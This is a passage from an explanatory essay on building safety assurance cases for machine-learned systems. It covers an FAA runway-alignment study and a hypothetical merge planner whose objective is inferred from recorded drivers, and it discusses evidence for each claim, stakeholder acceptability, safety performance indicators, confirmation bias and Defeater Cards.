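*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), a study for the FAA, examines a harder case. Its hypothetical level A system uses neural networks to estimate the angle between an aircraft and the runway centreline. Training data partly replace detailed requirements for such a network, so the Intent argument also requires that the data suit the operating conditions and contain no incorrect samples. Engineers can check whether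 a sample is correct when it records an angle, but not when it records a driver's decision to pull out.

Paul and colleagues limit their arguments to supervised learning and leave open how to test whether data represent complex conditions. Their report is not FAA policy, although the FAA and NASA are considering the properties as a basis for approving software that existing standards do not fit.

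### A case for the merge planner

An assurance case that covered the planner's objective would need a top claim about more than injuries, for example that the planner merges safely in its declared conditions and acceptably balances its own progress against other people's. The table outlines five supporting claims. "Accepted" means that authorities or published standards already recognise this kind of evidence, not that the planner would pass.

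| Claim | Possible evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A monitor bounds the hazards | Proof of the switching rule, tests of the sensors and fallback | Accepted, for hazards that engineers can write as limits |
| The planner performs adequately in its declared conditions | Scenario tests, road tests, crash rates | Accepted, for failures that testers can count |
| The recorded drivers are representative and competent | Sampling records, crash histories, expert review of merges | Research methods only, apart from checks on data coverage |
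| The learned weights are acceptable to the people affected | Surveys, panels, public consultation | None |
| The developers control changes | Version records, approval of updates, monitoring of cars in service | Accepted |

The claims about the monitor and the planner's performance have the strongest evidence, but the developers must not word either so broadly that it seems to cover the planner's choice between safe merges.

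For the **recorded drivers**, developers can use ordinary sampling methods to show that the recordings cover the planned roads, weather and traffic. It is harder to show that the drivers were competent. AMLAS-RL illustrates data accuracy with an example in which three experts check each image of a skin lesion. Three driving instructors could review each merge in the same way and provide useful evidence. But their agreement would show only that they share a standard, because they have no independent check like the biopsy that can show a doctor was wrong.

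Choosing representative drivers can also conflict with choosing competent ones. Suppose half the recorded drivers consider making another driver brake at 1 m/s² as bad as losing one second themselves, and the other half consider it as bad as losing three. If the developers discard the first group as inconsiderate, their estimate will be three seconds, and if they keep everyone, it will be lower. The rule for choosing competent drivers therefore partly determines the inferred objective, and the developers would have to justify that rule as they would a requirement.

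**Acceptability to the people affected** is the weakest part of the case. Bragg and Habli ask "Whose human values do we choose?" and want a case to identify the users and wider stakeholders, what is acceptable to them, and how to share risks and benefits fairly. Reward inference could describe the recorded drivers' preferences accurately without showing that anyone else accepts them, including the van's driver, who did not buy the car or agree to its merging style.

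Researchers can measure what a panel prefers, but no standard specifies who should be on it or how much agreement is enough. For instance, a merge might save a car four seconds but make a van brake at 2 m/s². Out of 100 people, 80 might accept the merge when they imagine being in the car, but only 40 when they imagine driving the van. An authority would have to decide which figure to use. The committee behind ACAS X settled a comparable trade-off, but nobody has done this for merging.

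Developers can show that they **control changes** by combining approval of software updates with safety performance indicators, which measure whether the claims in a case still hold on the road. UL 4600 requires these indicators, according to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024). Suppose a claim in the case is that at most one merge in 100 makes another driver brake harder than 2 m/s². If data from the cars show one in 50, the developers must act. Measuring whether people still accept the planner's behaviour is harder, since a driver who had to brake may not know where to complain.

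Strong support for four claims cannot make up for a lack of support for the fifth. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident in each of the four and 50% confident that the weights are acceptable. If the doubts are independent, the assessor should be only about 41% confident that all five claims hold, although the average of the five figures is 86%. The developers could limit the top claim to injuries and leave out acceptability, which would be a legitimate safety case but would not cover the inferred objective.

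### Confirmation bias and hidden gaps

The main criticism of assurance cases is that developers write them to support a conclusion they already favour. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) calls confirmation bias a natural concern for this reason. External reviewers help, but they usually see the case only occasionally and near the end. According to *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025), logical fallacies are also often subtle and implicit. For example, a case for the merge planner might treat a lack of complaints from van drivers as evidence that they accept its merges.

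The wheeled-vehicle example has such a gap. Its requirement limits every journey to 20 steps in unsafe zones, but the test results give an average. If half the journeys took 2 steps and half took 30, the average would be 16 and the vehicle would appear to pass, even though half its journeys broke the limit. The published reward formula also has a sign error that would give the vehicle ten points for hitting the obstacle. The low collision rate suggests this is only a misprint, but an assessor who relied on the document would need to notice it.

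*Assurance 2.0* recommends searching for defeaters throughout development and recording them in the case. Developers can also write a counter-case, an argument that the top claim is false. To write one for the merge planner, they would look for evidence of harm, such as logs showing that motorcyclists have to brake harder than lorry drivers.

Gohar, Hunter and colleagues warn in *Defeater Cards* (2026) that poor records of such doubts make it possible to game audits and project false confidence. They propose a standard card that records what each doubt is, who raised it and when, why it matters, where it applies and how the developers dealt with it. A card for the merge planner might record that a reviewer found most of the drivers came from one city where people drive impatiently, that this could make *b* too low, and that the developers then added recordings from elsewhere.

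These remedies can show that evidence is missing, but they can't supply it. Developers could still raise the doubt about acceptability, list it as residual and declare the case complete. An authority should therefore decide for itself which doubts are small enough to leave unresolved.

There is little evidence that the remedies work. Gohar and colleagues based their card on 46 papers and tried it in two case studies, which shows that engineers can use it but not that they find more errors with it. They leave user studies to future work. The separate verification team in the AMLAS-RL example found a problem that the developers' tests had missed, and the battery project reported that it could not fully show Intent. Both results are encouraging, but each is a single example without a comparison group. A better test would be to plant errors in a safety case and compare how many of them reviewers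 find with and without the card.
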